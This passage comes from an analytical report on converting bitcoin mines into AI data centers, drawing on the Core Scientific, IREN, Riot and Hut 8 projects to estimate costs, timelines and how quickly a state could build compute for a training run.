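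The distance between racks also matters, so Microsoft put its racks on two floors to shorten the cables. Mining sheds are often long and low, but operators could keep cables short by grouping dense racks at one end. Keeping the network running takes skilled staff and automated repair, since a cluster of 100,000 chips can have dozens of faulty connections a day even when each optical part is very reliable.

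The link to the outside world is less demanding. Mohammadi and colleagues put the largest training datasets at around a petabyte (a million gigabytes). A connection of 10 gigabits per second could deliver that in about nine days, and a truck could bring it on disks sooner. Bajarin's warning that a site without enough fiber can be effectively unusable for large AI clusters is therefore too strong for a training run at one site.

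### Three ways to convert a mine

Replacing the machines and keeping the building, as IREN did at Prince George, looks like the quickest option. The substation, the walls and much of the air cooling stay, and the owner adds new racks, a network to connect the chips and better power distribution. IREN lists more than 23,000 AI chips installed or on order for the 50 MW site. This approach requires a well-built mine, because a row of open-sided sheds would have little worth keeping. It also limits the owner to air-cooled servers.

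A refit keeps the building's shell and replaces most of what is inside. Riot Platforms, a bitcoin miner with two large sites in Texas, did this at Rockdale for the chipmaker AMD. Blockspace's *Riot Inks AI Hosting Deal with AMD* reports that Riot planned to retrofit an existing building to AMD's high-density specifications for $89.8 million, or $3.6 million per megawatt. Riot delivered the full 25 MW of critical IT load by the end of June 2026. AMD had exercised an option on an adjacent 25 MW before that delivery was complete. In MarketBeat's *Riot Platforms Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Riot's chief executive, Jason Les, put the cost of the expansion at $3.3 million per megawatt, lower because the first phase had already prepared the building.

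The third approach is to leave the old building alone and put up a new hall beside the substation. This reuses only the land, the grid connection and some of the high-voltage equipment. In August 2026, Riot Platforms (2026) announced a 191 MW data center of this kind at Rockdale for an unnamed AI developer, with the first half due in December 2027 and the rest by June 2028. At its other site, Corsicana, Riot plans 756 MW of critical IT load on 1 GW of approved power, or about 1.3 MW of approved power per megawatt of IT load.

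New halls cost more, but their owners can choose the power density. Applied Digital designed its Ellendale building for racks of more than 300 kW. Riot's standard building has room for full liquid cooling, so it can take denser equipment later without a retrofit. Smolaks reported in July 2025 that Nvidia intended to ship racks of more than 500 kW by the end of 2027, so this headroom matters to a landlord with a 20-year lease. The mine can also keep running while the new hall is built, if the connection has enough power for both.

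| Conversion | What stays | What it can host | Cost per MW of critical IT load, without chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New machines in the old building | Substation, building, much of the cooling | Air-cooled racks, up to 70 kW at Prince George | Probably the lowest |
| Refit of the old building | Substation, shell | Dense racks, if the new cooling can handle them | $3.3–3.6 million for the landlord, plus the tenant's share |
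| New hall beside the substation | Land, grid connection, some high-voltage equipment | 130 kW racks, or more than 300 kW by design | $6–13 million |

### What a converted megawatt costs

Published costs per megawatt range from $1.5 million to $40 million, largely because they count different things.

| Cost per MW | What it covers | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1.5 million | Part of a 70 MW expansion at Denton, Texas | Core Scientific; CoreWeave pays the rest |
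| $3.3–3.6 million | Refit at Rockdale, without AMD's own equipment | Riot |
| $6–8 million | Liquid-cooled AI data center, without chips | The builder |
| $10–13 million | The same with extensive backup, without chips | The builder |
| About $18 million | B200 chips and related equipment, without a building | The owner of the chips |
| $40 million | Data center with chips | The owner of both |

In February 2025, Core Scientific, the landlord at Denton, agreed to fund $104 million of the work there, and CoreWeave took responsibility for the additional capital spending. The announcement didn't say how much CoreWeave would add. Core Scientific's contribution comes to about $1.5 million per megawatt across the site's 70 MW, which is far below the full cost of converting a mine.

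Riot's accounts give a better idea of the full cost of a refit. The company buys and installs equipment specific to AMD, and AMD reimburses the cost and pays a fee. Riot recorded $32.2 million of revenue from this work in the first quarter of 2026 and $18.3 million in the second. If all of it was for the first 25 MW, it raises the total by $2 million per megawatt, to about $5.6 million. The true figure could be lower, because the revenue includes Riot's fee and perhaps early work on the expansion, or higher if AMD also bought equipment directly.

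New halls cost more. Bajarin's benchmarks are $6–8 million per megawatt for liquid-cooled construction and $10–13 million for a Tier 3 site, where staff can service any part of the power and cooling systems without shutting down the servers. Song and colleagues give $10–11 million for Dallas, $14–18 million for Tokyo and $6–7 million for Mumbai. These figures exclude chips, unlike the $40 million estimate from J.P. Morgan that Cambridge cites.

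The figures are also not directly comparable, because Riot's is per megawatt of critical IT load and the $18 million for chips is per megawatt of a site's gross power. Refitting a mine with 100 MW of gross power and 71 MW of critical IT load would cost about $400 million, at $5.6 million per megawatt of IT load. Filling it with chips at IREN's 2025 prices would cost another $1.8 billion. A state that already has the chips has therefore paid for most of the project, and would have good reason to spend extra on the building if that saved time.

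### What a tenant demands and what a training run needs

A government that wants one training run can do without nearly all of what commercial tenants want from a data center. Those tenants pay for dependable service and want a building they can use for a decade or more, so they may ask for two power feeds, a full set of generators, Tier 3 maintenance, separate fiber routes and room for denser racks. Bajarin says the largest cloud companies also prefer standard designs, and that getting several internal teams to agree to an unusual building can be a bigger obstacle than the physical work.

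Microsoft's Atlanta site is strong evidence that backup power is optional for training. The company left out on-site generators, UPS systems and duplicate power connections for its AI chips, which it says saved money and brought the site into use sooner. It could do so because it chose a location where it expects grid power to be available 99.99% of the time. Many mines would have less reliable power, but even at 99.9% availability, a 13-week run would lose only about two hours to the outages themselves. The number of interruptions would matter more, because each one forces a restart.

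A government still cannot waive the physical requirements of a training run. The transformers and wiring must carry the full load at the right voltage, and the cooling must remove the heat produced at peak power. The chips need a fast network between them, storage that can keep up, and a clean, dry building that can bear their weight. Operators must also keep power swings small enough to avoid tripping breakers or damaging generators. A small battery system for storage and controls would be sensible, since a damaged checkpoint could set training back much further than an ordinary restart.

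Bajarin's benchmarks suggest that a new hall without the extra redundancy costs around 40% less than a Tier 3 one. Cooling accounts for much of the remaining cost, and how much cooling a state has to build depends on which chips it owns. Racks of 72 chips would require liquid cooling throughout. Air-cooled servers could go into a good mine with far less construction, but the connections between many of the chips would be slower.

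## Core Scientific's conversions in Texas and North Carolina

The most detailed public record of how long a conversion takes comes from two former mines that Core Scientific rebuilt for CoreWeave, in Denton, Texas, and Marble, North Carolina. Denton reached its full load 20 months after construction began. Marble took a little over 22 months from when the deal was announced.

### Austin and the CoreWeave contracts

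In March 2024, Core Scientific announced that it would supply CoreWeave with up to 16 MW in Austin, Texas. It delivered that capacity ahead of schedule, by the second quarter of the year, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q2 2024 earnings summary* (2026). The site was a leased data center that had formerly housed Hewlett Packard, not a converted mine. It already met the Tier 3 standard, so it had the backup power and cooling that a mine lacks. The delivery time therefore shows how quickly a company can move AI servers into a finished data center, not how quickly a state in breakout could convert a mine, which is a much larger job.

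Core Scientific was still planning to grow as a miner at that point. The same release listed 724 MW of operating capacity at seven data centers and a planned 372 MW of new mining at its two Texas sites. CoreWeave's demand soon changed those plans. By the time of Core Scientific's second-quarter results, AI contracts covered up to 398 MW, most of it for CoreWeave. Later in 2024, CoreWeave exercised its last option, for 120 MW, bringing the total to about 500 MW, according to the trade publication Data Center Dynamics. The Denton expansion of February 2025 raised it to about 590 MW. The main contracts run for 12 years, and CoreWeave plans to pass Denton's capacity on to OpenAI.

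### Denton and Marble month by month

Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Denton TX* and *CoreWeave Marble NC* give dated estimates of the power available to computing equipment at each site. The table also includes a December 2025 figure for Marble from Core Scientific's March 2026 call with investors, transcribed in MarketBeat's *Core Scientific Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026).

| Date | Denton | Marble |
| --- | --- | --- |
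| June 2024 | – | Deal announced |
| November 2024 | Construction starts | – |
| May 2025 | 8 MW | – |
| December 2025 | 67 MW | 36 MW |
| March 2026 | 131 MW | 36 MW |
| May 2026 | – | 65 MW |
| July 2026 | 262 MW | 65 MW |
| May 2027 (planned) | 282 MW | 65 MW |

Core Scientific delivered the first 8 MW at Denton seven months after construction began, half of the campus after 16 months, and the other half only four months later. These intervals leave out the time it spent winning the contract, designing the halls and ordering equipment. A state's breakout time would include similar preparation.

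Marble's conversion time is counted from the deal, which came before the work began. Core Scientific expected to begin modifying the site in the second half of 2024, so the work took between 16 and 22 months if it started on time. The company had planned to get about 70 MW for CoreWeave from 100 MW of its own infrastructure, and it delivered 65 MW. That is slightly less than the 67 to 77 MW expected after the usual allowance for cooling and losses.

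The whole Marble site had power before the end of 2025, but CoreWeave didn't receive the third and last hall until 2026. Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), from 6 May, records the full handover. On the March call, chief executive Adam Sullivan said energized capacity is generally within 90 days of billing. During that time the company commissions the hall, testing its power and cooling systems before the customer's chips depend on them.

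Both projects required more than replacing the machines in an old building. A Texas state filing describes the Denton project as a conversion of existing mining buildings, with further construction around them, and contractors there had to pour concrete. Core Scientific's conversions also involved demolishing some of the existing mining property, and the company had to correct its accounts because it had kept the value of that property on its books.

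One small project at Denton does look like a plain refit. Core Scientific scheduled nine months, from September 2026 to May 2027, to turn an existing building of about 28,000 square feet into a data hall. Epoch AI expects the hall to add 20 MW. The campus's power supply and contractors are already in place.

### Where the estimates come from

Epoch AI usually starts by measuring a site's chillers and cooling towers in satellite and aerial images. It works out how much power this cooling equipment could support and checks the answer against permits and company statements. It then allows for cooling and losses to get the power available to the computing equipment.

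Epoch AI thinks Denton uses Nvidia B200 chips, and on that basis estimates that the full campus can perform 5 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 8-bit precision. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵, so Denton has the capacity of roughly 253,000 H100s. That is two and a half times the capacity of the leading data center of mid-2024, and about 18% of what Epoch AI expected from Colossus 2 in 2026.

Most of the megawatt figures for these two sites, however, come from Core Scientific. Epoch AI lists only two high-resolution images of Denton and one of Marble, and uses them mainly to check the company's account. In an image from 23 February 2026, Denton's three northern buildings were largely complete, one southern hall had most of its equipment, and the other southern buildings were under construction. A week later, the company told investors it was billing for 90 MW in the north and 41 MW in the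 south. By early July, no construction was visible at any of the seven buildings.

The images are good evidence that the buildings exist, but they can't show how many servers are running inside. The computing estimates are less consistent than the power figures. Epoch AI assumes the same chip at both sites but estimates about a quarter more computing per megawatt at Marble than at Denton, so at least one estimate is probably inaccurate.

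### Promised dates and actual dates

Core Scientific came close to its long-range target for CoreWeave and badly missed a target that was only months away.

| Promise | When made | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 MW ready for CoreWeave by the second half of 2026 | 2024 | 485 MW billable at the end of September 2026 |
| 250 MW billable by the end of 2025 | Fall 2025 | About 120 MW; 243 MW by early May 2026 |
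| More than 450 MW billable by the end of summer 2026 | May 2026 | 437 MW in mid-July, 485 MW at the end of September |
| All 590 MW by early 2027 | March 2026 | About 100 MW still in testing in November 2026 |

The first row makes the conversions look closer to schedule than they were, because CoreWeave's total includes new buildings at Dalton, Georgia, and a site in Muskogee, Oklahoma, a state where Core Scientific had no site in early 2024. Without these additions, the company would have been far short of 500 MW.

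Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q3 2025 earnings summary* gives the 250 MW target. Denton, Marble and Austin together had about 120 MW by the end of 2025, less than half the target. Company forecasts for converted mines therefore deserve some suspicion, even when the deadline is close.

Delays had already appeared at Denton. When the first 8 MW started running in May 2025, Core Scientific had scheduled another 40 MW for the end of June. Its accounts suggest this capacity came late. At the rates the company later reported, 40 MW would bring in about $14 million a quarter, but revenue from data center tenants rose by only about $4 million between the second and third quarters of 2025.

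Heavy rain and wind in the summer of 2025 stopped contractors from pouring concrete and delayed the Denton project by about 60 days, according to TheEnergyMag's *Weather Disruptions Delay CoreWeave, Core Scientific AI Data Center in Texas*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Completion slipped by several months in all, partly because of later design changes. If the 60-day delay affected the whole campus, Denton would otherwise have taken about 18 months.

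Core Scientific kept changing its designs because the chips it was building for kept changing. Matt Brown, the company's chief operating officer, told investors in March 2026 that every quarter of 2025 had brought new chips, higher power densities and new approaches to cooling. By May, the company had made more than 150 design changes across its CoreWeave sites. A state that already had its chips could settle the design at the start and avoid many of these revisions, though it would still have to deal with the weather.

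When asked in May what had been harder than expected, Brown named "brownfield conversions", the industry's term for rebuilding on a site already in use. He said retrofitting an existing building can sometimes be faster, but it needs a lot of custom work and its delivery dates are hard to predict. The company now plans new buildings with a standard design. Brown wanted investors to like this strategy, but he was also admitting a mistake, which makes his remark more credible than most on an earnings call.

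Sullivan thinks people overstate power as a bottleneck. On the March call, he said that equipment with long lead times and experienced contractors were often harder to secure than power, and that Core Scientific already had more power in its pipeline than it could build on for several years. Core Scientific has power to sell, so it has reasons to say this, but Denton is evidence for his view because the site had a working grid connection from the first day and still needed 20 months. The five CoreWeave projects under construction in 2025 also required a lot of labor, with an average of 3,300 workers on site and more than five million hours of work that year.

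### How quickly the chips went in

CoreWeave filled Denton's halls quickly once they were ready. The site had received only a few racks by November 2025 but had more than 16,000 GPUs in place by the end of December, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Deploys 16,000 GPUs at Delayed Texas Data Center for OpenAI*, which relies on internal CoreWeave messages obtained by The Information. On one day, staff brought more than 2,000 GPUs online, or about 28 racks if each rack held 72.

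By early March 2026, Core Scientific said Denton's 130 MW was supporting more than 50,000 GPUs. If all of them were already installed, CoreWeave had added about 34,000 in nine weeks, or roughly 550 a day. At the same density, the complete campus would hold about 100,000 GPUs. Installing that many would take six months at 550 a day, or seven weeks at the best day's rate.

Most of this work can overlap with construction, because the halls open one at a time. A 41 MW hall at Denton holds about 16,000 GPUs, so filling the last hall at 550 GPUs a day would take about a month. Installing chips would add weeks to a breakout if the state had the chips waiting and enough trained staff to connect them.

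The November report also casts doubt on Denton's first milestone. The 8 MW that Core Scientific began billing for in May 2025 could have powered about 3,000 of these GPUs, or more than 40 racks. That seems inconsistent with "a few racks" half a year later, unless the CoreWeave messages concerned only the new cluster for OpenAI. The tenant may also have been paying for a hall it had not yet filled, in which case Denton did little AI computing until December 2025, about 14 months after construction began.

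Those 14 months are no shorter than the 13-month average that Phillips-Robins and colleagues found for new American sites with their own generators. The starting points may differ by a few months, and weather delayed Denton by two months. Even so, the mine's existing grid connection seems to have saved Core Scientific the wait for a new one without making the project faster than a new site with its own generators.

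### How much of the 485 MW is in former mines

NewsBTC reports that Core Scientific was billing for 485 MW on 30 September 2026, a figure the company announced on 5 November. *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave rents all of it. The company doesn't give a breakdown by site with that figure. The table below is an estimate based on the sizes of the finished sites, with the remaining megawatts assigned to Dalton's second phase.

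| Site | Planned for CoreWeave | Billable, September 2026 (estimate) | Type of site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denton, Texas | 262 MW | 262 MW | Former mine |
| Marble, North Carolina | 65 MW | 65 MW | Former mine |
| Muskogee, Oklahoma | 70 MW | 70 MW | New campus |
| Dalton, Georgia, phase one | 30 MW | 30 MW | New building |
| Dalton, Georgia, phase two | 145 MW | 42 MW | New building |
| Austin, Texas | 16 MW | 16 MW | Former Hewlett Packard data center |

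About 327 MW, or two-thirds of the total, is therefore in former mines. The share that uses power once supplied to mining could be higher. Core Scientific calls Dalton a greenfield campus, but it also describes Dalton as an existing location, and it already had two mining sites in Georgia in early 2024. If Dalton's AI halls draw on an old mining connection, the share using former mining power rises to about 82%.

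Core Scientific also uses "greenfield" more loosely than planners do. In May 2026, Brown applied the word to all of the company's future projects, including Pecos, where a mine was using 300 MW. The building at Pecos is new but uses the mine's existing grid connection, so it counts as a converted mine for the purposes of breakout.

### Pecos and the end of mining

The Pecos conversion will show whether building a standard new hall on a mine's land avoids the problems at Denton. Core Scientific began the conversion in early 2026 with a 431,000-square-foot building with 185 MW for tenants. By March it had hired a general contractor and secured the equipment with the longest lead times. In May the crew was moving on to the foundations, and precast concrete walls were arriving. By late July the walls were going up and major equipment was reaching the site, according to AllMind's *Q2 2026 Core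 Scientific Inc Earnings Call* (2026).

The building will house Helios systems, which AMD sells as complete racks. In March, Core Scientific expected the first delivery in early 2027; by July, it expected it in the first half of 2027. If the company meets that date, Pecos will have taken between 12 and 17 months to supply its first AI capacity, compared with seven at Denton. The comparison is rough because Pecos's first delivery may be much larger than Denton's 8 MW. Pecos also needs better communications, and the company is adding backup fiber and a new connection point in Midland, Texas.

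Core Scientific has brought forward its exit from mining. Its own hashrate fell by a fifth in the year to the third quarter of 2025 as it moved power to AI, according to Blockspace's *Core Scientific releases Q3 2025 earnings, reports 45% boost to AI revenue* (2025). In March 2026, Sullivan expected to dedicate every megawatt to data center tenants within three years. In May he thought one or two sites would still be mining at the end of the year, but on the November call he said the company expected to stop completely by then. Ehsan points out that the written results give no date for this.

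Core Scientific had a financial reason to convert its sites quickly. For much of 2026, it mined mainly to recover some of the cost of electricity it had already agreed to buy. In the third quarter, mining for its own account brought in $12.3 million in revenue but made a gross loss of $7.5 million, according to *Core Scientific Exits Bitcoin Mining by End of 2026* (Chowdhary, 2026). By the end of September, the company was running about half as many machines as in January.

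If mining ends on schedule, the 300 MW at Pecos may have no large user until the first AI hall opens in 2027. The contracts with CoreWeave and AMD don't cover Core Scientific's sites in Kentucky and North Dakota, so those grid connections could go unused for longer unless the company finds other tenants or sells them.

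## IREN, Hut 8 and other mining firms

Core Scientific provides the building and the power, and its tenants bring the chips. IREN, a mining firm based in Sydney, buys the chips itself and sells computing time, so a government that took over one of its AI sites could get working hardware along with the grid connection. To convert its mines, IREN is replacing mining machines with AI chips in the same buildings in British Columbia and building new halls beside a mine at Childress, Texas. Both projects give some idea of how fast a firm can add AI chips where it already has power. Hut 8's River Bend campus in Louisiana doesn't show how long a conversion takes, because the site was empty land.

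### British Columbia: AI chips in mining buildings

IREN's three mines in the province have 160 MW between them, according to the site list on IREN's *Childress* page.

| Site | Power | Cooling | AI chips | Progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prince George | 50 MW | Air, plus a 10 MW liquid-cooled building | More than 23,000 installed or on order | Retrofit under way by August 2025 |
| Mackenzie | 80 MW | Air, with a liquid-cooled building to follow | About $2.7 billion worth planned | Financed in August 2026 |
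| Canal Flats | 30 MW | Liquid-cooled addition planned for 2027 | – | Swap announced in November 2025 |

IREN started its conversions at Prince George. In its August 2025 update, it reported that the retrofits there were on schedule and that it expected about 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips over the following months. According to 24/7 Wall St. (2025), more than 4,500 of its planned chips were GB300s, which need liquid cooling. The GB300s would fill about 63 racks, each drawing roughly 160 kW if together they used all 10 MW of the new building. On its November 2025 investor call, IREN said it would also replace mining machines with GPUs at Mackenzie and Canal Flats.

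By the end of June 2026, IREN had 41 MW of IT load in operation, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), a Chinese-language account of its November 2026 investor call. IREN had not yet delivered its first new hall in Texas, so nearly all of the 41 MW was presumably in British Columbia. At the ratio of total to IT power that IREN reports for Prince George, that load would draw about 45 MW from the grid, or 28% of the three mines' power capacity. Three months later the total was 93 MW, including 50 MW at the new Texas hall, so the older sites had gained only about 2 MW.

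The retrofit was under way ten months before IREN reached 41 MW. That is only a rough guide to how long the building work took, because IREN already had some AI chips when the retrofit began and spent part of the ten months waiting for more. Much of the capacity probably came into use in the spring of 2026, since IREN's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in August, shows AI revenue rising from $33.6 million in the first quarter of the year to $70.5 million in the second.

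The same filing describes a $2.4 billion loan that covers 90% of the cost of air-cooled AI chips for Mackenzie. If all the chips go into the site's current 80 MW, it will hold about $33 million of hardware per megawatt, compared with the $18 million implied by IREN's 2025 order for Prince George. IREN has since secured 100 MW at Mackenzie and begun leveling ground for a liquid-cooled building.

At the density IREN planned for Prince George, the three mines could together hold 64,000 B200 chips, which have the computing power of about 160,000 H100s. That is more computing power than the leading data center had in mid-2024. But the mines are far apart, so a state would have to split a training run between them or use only the largest one.

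### Childress: new halls beside a mine

Childress has 750 MW of grid capacity, nearly five times as much as the Canadian mines combined. IREN began mining there in 2023. It owns the substations, and two separate fiber routes serve the site. The grid equipment was still incomplete in June 2025, when IREN (2025) reported that a second large transformer had arrived, which would let the site draw the full 750 MW.

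IREN is building four liquid-cooled halls at Childress, called Horizon 1 to 4, each with 50 MW of critical IT load. Microsoft will use all four under a five-year, $9.7 billion contract from November 2025. The halls together need about 260 to 280 MW of gross power, a little over a third of the site's connection. At Denton's density, one hall would hold about 20,000 GPUs, and all four would have the computing power of roughly 190,000 H100s. That is about a seventh of what Epoch AI expected from Colossus 2 in 2026.

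| Hall | Promised delivery | Position in November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Horizon 1 | Fourth quarter of 2025 | Accepted by Microsoft in August 2026 |
| Horizon 2 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Built, with powered racks and installed GPUs; testing under way |
| Horizon 3 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | All GPUs on site and three rooms powered |
| Horizon 4 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | GPUs due within weeks |

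Horizon 1 took about 14 months. Construction began in June 2025, according to 金融界's *IREN(IREN.US)Q1 AI云收入环比暴增182% 200亿美元订单积压在手* (2026), and IREN (2026) announced Microsoft's acceptance on 13 August 2026, before the November completion date given in that article. Daniel Roberts, IREN's co-chief executive, contrasts the 14 months with the property firm JLL's 18-month benchmark for building a 50 MW data center without installing GPUs.

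The comparison makes IREN look somewhat better than it should. Equipment with long lead times was already arriving in early June 2025, so the company had designed the hall and placed major orders before the counted period began. It had also promised to finish within about six months of breaking ground. The Microsoft contract came midway through the quarter when Horizon 1 was due, and the new customer's requirements may explain part of the delay. More than 3,000 people worked on the site.

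Fourteen months is longer than the seven Denton took to deliver its first power, but that first delivery was only 8 MW. The owner didn't have to wait for a grid connection because the mine already had one, as at Denton, but the work took about as long as at a new American site with its own generators.

IREN's accounts support the August date. In May, IREN (2026) put the average annual revenue from the Microsoft contract at $1.9 billion, or $475 million per hall. At that rate, Horizon 1 would have earned about $62 million between 13 August and the end of September, close to the $65 million of AI leasing revenue that IREN reported for the quarter. Microsoft was very probably paying for the hall, so it counts as billable capacity.

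After accepting Horizon 1, Microsoft asked IREN to reconfigure and upgrade part of the network so that all 200 MW could serve the newest frontier models. IREN now expects to finish delivery in January 2027 and has warned that it could slip to the end of February. Roberts says the change involves new cables, labor and a different way of carrying out the work, at trivial extra cost. He had reason to play it down, because IREN's shares had just fallen 17% on a day when Reuters reported that Microsoft was scrutinizing suppliers like IREN more closely. But if his account of Horizon 2 and 3 is accurate, the main obstacle there is the network, since the chips and power have already arrived.

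A state could refuse such late changes but would still have to test the network. Horizon 2 shows that a hall full of powered chips may be weeks or months from use.

The delay also means IREN will miss its target of 300 MW of IT load by the end of 2026, unless it counts halls it has built but not handed over. Without Horizon 2 to 4, the planned total falls to about 150 MW.

At Childress, IREN will also try to repeat its Canadian approach on a larger site. In May 2026, it announced a contract with Nvidia that will use 60 MW of the site's existing air-cooled data centers from early 2027. IREN's software lets it install more GPUs than the power supply could run at full speed, and slows them down in the rare moments when they would exceed the limit. A state with a fixed grid connection and plenty of chips could do the same.

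### Less mining, but not yet much AI

IREN is shutting down its mining machines much faster than it is bringing AI chips into use. Mining revenue fell from $111.2 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $28 million in the third, and the company aimed to be nearly finished with mining by the end of December. It wrote off $638.8 million in the year to June, mostly because it was retiring mining hardware.

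A rough calculation suggests that about 570 MW of the 910 MW at IREN's four mining sites is now idle. An S21 XP mining machine earned $59 per megawatt-hour in early December, and at that rate $28 million of quarterly mining revenue implies an average load of about 215 MW. The 93 MW of AI servers would need about 125 MW from the grid. The true mining load may have been lower, because mining paid better in the summer than in December, or higher, if IREN's machines were less efficient than the S21 XP.

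Some of this power is unused because the halls that will draw it are not quite ready, but difficulty raising money is also slowing IREN down. In November the company cut its planned spending for the fiscal year, and it still had to raise about $6 billion of the remaining $15 billion. Roberts blamed conditions in the financial markets. A government could pay for the work itself, and it would find hundreds of megawatts available without switching off any mining machines.

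IREN says it has secured more than 5 GW of grid power, and its four mining sites account for less than a fifth of that. The rest is at new campuses such as Sweetwater in Texas. In June 2025, IREN planned to energize 1.4 GW there in April 2026. By November 2026 the first Sweetwater site was connected, with a capacity of 1.54 GW, but its data centers were still under construction. ERCOT has included both Sweetwater sites, which total 2 GW, in its Batch Zero process.

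There is no conversion time for Sweetwater because nobody mined there. But its grid connection, twice as large as the one at Childress, would be as useful to a state in breakout as a mine's. Roberts says a developer who starts looking for large-scale power now will easily wait into the 2030s. He is selling that kind of power, but the long queues in Texas make his claim plausible for very large sites.

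### Hut 8's new campus and its mining tenant

River Bend is also a new campus. In December 2025, Hut 8 announced that the cloud company Fluidstack would lease 245 MW of critical IT load there. The project shows that a mining firm can win AI customers and build for them, but it doesn't replace any mining at the site.

Hut 8 is now trying to recover power from its existing mines, most of which it rents to American Bitcoin, a mining company it controls. The details come from Basis Desk's *Bitcoin Miners Restructure Power and Evict Rigs for AI* (2026), an AI-generated article that cites company filings. On 27 November 2026, the two companies agreed that Hut 8 could buy out American Bitcoin's hosting contracts and require it to leave within 45 days of a notice. Hut 8 served the first notice at the same time, covering about 200 MW and machines that perform 14.9 exahashes (billion billion hashes)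 per second.

Those figures closely match Vega, a mine of about 205 MW that Hut 8 opened in the Texas Panhandle in 2025, so the notice probably concerns that site. If the 45 days began on 27 November, American Bitcoin has until 11 January 2027 to remove its machines.

So far, Hut 8 has 200 MW of mining under notice, but no confirmed displacement. After the machines leave, the company must still build or refit the halls. 200 MW of gross power could supply 134 to 154 MW of critical IT load, with the usual allowance for cooling and losses.

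American Bitcoin, the tenant, expects to receive about $243 million for vacating the first 200 MW, most of it in monthly payments over three years. That is about $1.2 million per megawatt, which matches Cambridge's highest estimate for building new mining capacity. The whole buyout could cost about $460 million. A government could order the machines out without negotiating, but it would still need people to disconnect and move them. The 45-day deadline suggests that Hut 8 expects removal to take weeks, and a state could order cooling equipment and prepare the network in the meantime.

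### Other mining firms

Soluna, a smaller miner, also had to renegotiate its contracts before it could use its own power for AI. On 3 December 2026 it agreed to pay the investment firm Spring Lane Capital $10 million and give it stakes in three planned AI projects, according to Basis Desk. In return, Soluna can move power from its Dorothy 2 and Kati 1 mines in Texas to new AI buildings without Spring Lane's consent. Both mines were still earning money from mining and hosting, so the agreement hasn't yet freed any power for AI.

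The same article groups these deals with the mining firm MARA's purchase of Long Ridge, a 505 MW power plant. The plant could supply future AI data centers, but the purchase was not a mine conversion.

Keel Infrastructure, formerly Bitfarms, plans a more drastic conversion. Tully describes Gagnon's idea as demolishing the mines, selling the machines and using the power for new plants on the same land, from Québec to Washington State. In Québec, Keel would also have to deal with the rules that restrict some power to mining.

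TeraWulf and Cipher have both signed large AI customers. *Bitcoin Miner AI Data Centers*, a page that tracks the industry, lists Fluidstack and Core42 as TeraWulf's tenants and Amazon's cloud business and Fluidstack as Cipher's. TeraWulf is putting new halls beside its mine at Lake Mariner, New York, while Cipher's Barber Lake site in Texas is a new campus. Galaxy, a digital-asset company, bought the Helios mine in Texas in 2022 and has been building AI halls there for CoreWeave. All three projects use new buildings, so they are not evidence of how quickly a firm could refit an old one.

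Riot's first project for AMD is the clearest example of a finished refit among these firms, but it supplies only 25 MW. The larger projects at mining sites all involve new halls, and most are years from full load or have no firm public date.

| Firm and site | Planned or delivered AI capacity | Kind of conversion | Delivery | Status in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riot, Rockdale (AMD) | 25 MW of critical IT load | Refit of an old building | Complete by June 2026 | Delivered |
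| Riot, Rockdale (AMD expansion) | 25 MW of critical IT load | Refit | – | AMD has exercised its option |
| Riot, Rockdale (unnamed AI developer) | 191 MW | New hall beside the substation | December 2027 to June 2028 | Announced |
| Riot, Corsicana | 756 MW of critical IT load | New halls | – | Planned |
| Soluna, Dorothy 3B | About 75 MW of gross power | New hall using a mine's power | – | Planned |
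| Soluna, Kati 2 | About 166 MW of gross power in the first phase | New halls using a mine's power | – | Planned |
| Keel, several sites | – | New plants on demolished mines | – | Leaving mining |

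## What sets the conversion time, and how far a state could shorten it

IREN and Core Scientific had grid power at their mines from the first day, but their large AI halls still took 14 to 20 months. Current delivery times suggest they spent much of that time waiting for equipment. A government in a hurry could shorten this wait a lot, though it could shorten installation and testing somewhat less. The fastest large data center on record took about four months, which is a reasonable guess at the minimum.

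### The order of the work

Converting a mining site involves seven main jobs, several of which can overlap. The times below are for roughly 100 MW of critical IT load, and those for design and civil works are rough estimates.

| Job | Time | Earliest start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Design and permits | 2–4 months | Immediately |
| Ordering and delivery of equipment | 7–18 months | When the design fixes voltages and sizes |
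| Removal of mining machines | About 6 weeks | Immediately |
| Civil works (foundations, floors, walls) | 3–6 months | When the machines are out, or immediately for a new hall |
| Electrical, cooling and network installation | About 5 months, including the first racks | When the building is closed and equipment arrives |
| Testing | Up to 3 months | Hall by hall |
| Chip installation | 1–3 months per hall | Hall by hall, partly during installation and testing |

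The five-month estimate for installation comes from Epoch AI, which assumes, when it has no better evidence, that a data center begins operating 150 days after builders finish the roof. This allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network.

Miners can leave and builders can pour floors while a factory is still making the switchgear. A rough formula for the whole job is therefore

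conversion time ≈ design + max(equipment delivery, clearing and civil works) + installation and testing.

A developer with good suppliers might need two months for design, seven to nine for delivery and five for installation, for a total of 14 to 16 months. A developer at the back of the queue might wait 12 to 18 months for switchgear, which brings the total to between 19 and 25. In both cases, the longest chain of tasks runs from the design, through the equipment order, to the tests in the last hall. A government that evicted the miners in one week instead of six would save no time unless the equipment also came sooner.

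Real projects tend to take longer than the low end of the formula. IREN's first hall at Childress took 14 months, not counting design and early orders, and Denton took 20.

### Current delivery times

The construction consultancy Linesight tracks how long data center builders wait for equipment, and its *Supply chain* (2026) draws on a second-quarter survey from that year. Foley & Lardner reports longer waits for some items, based on figures that include a contractor's 2026 procurement data.

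| Equipment | Delivery time | Does a converted mine need it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large power transformers | 128 weeks on average (Foley & Lardner) | Usually not, because the substation has them |
| Large generators | 100–105 weeks in the Americas (Linesight), 85–90 in Asia-Pacific and the Gulf (Linesight) | Only for backup |
| Medium-voltage switchgear | Low 30s to 40 weeks (Linesight) or 52–80 weeks (Foley & Lardner) | Usually |
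| Smaller transformers near the halls | 40–65 weeks (Foley & Lardner) | Usually, because AI halls use a higher voltage |
| Chillers and most other cooling equipment | 26–40 weeks (Linesight) | Yes, unless outside air is enough |
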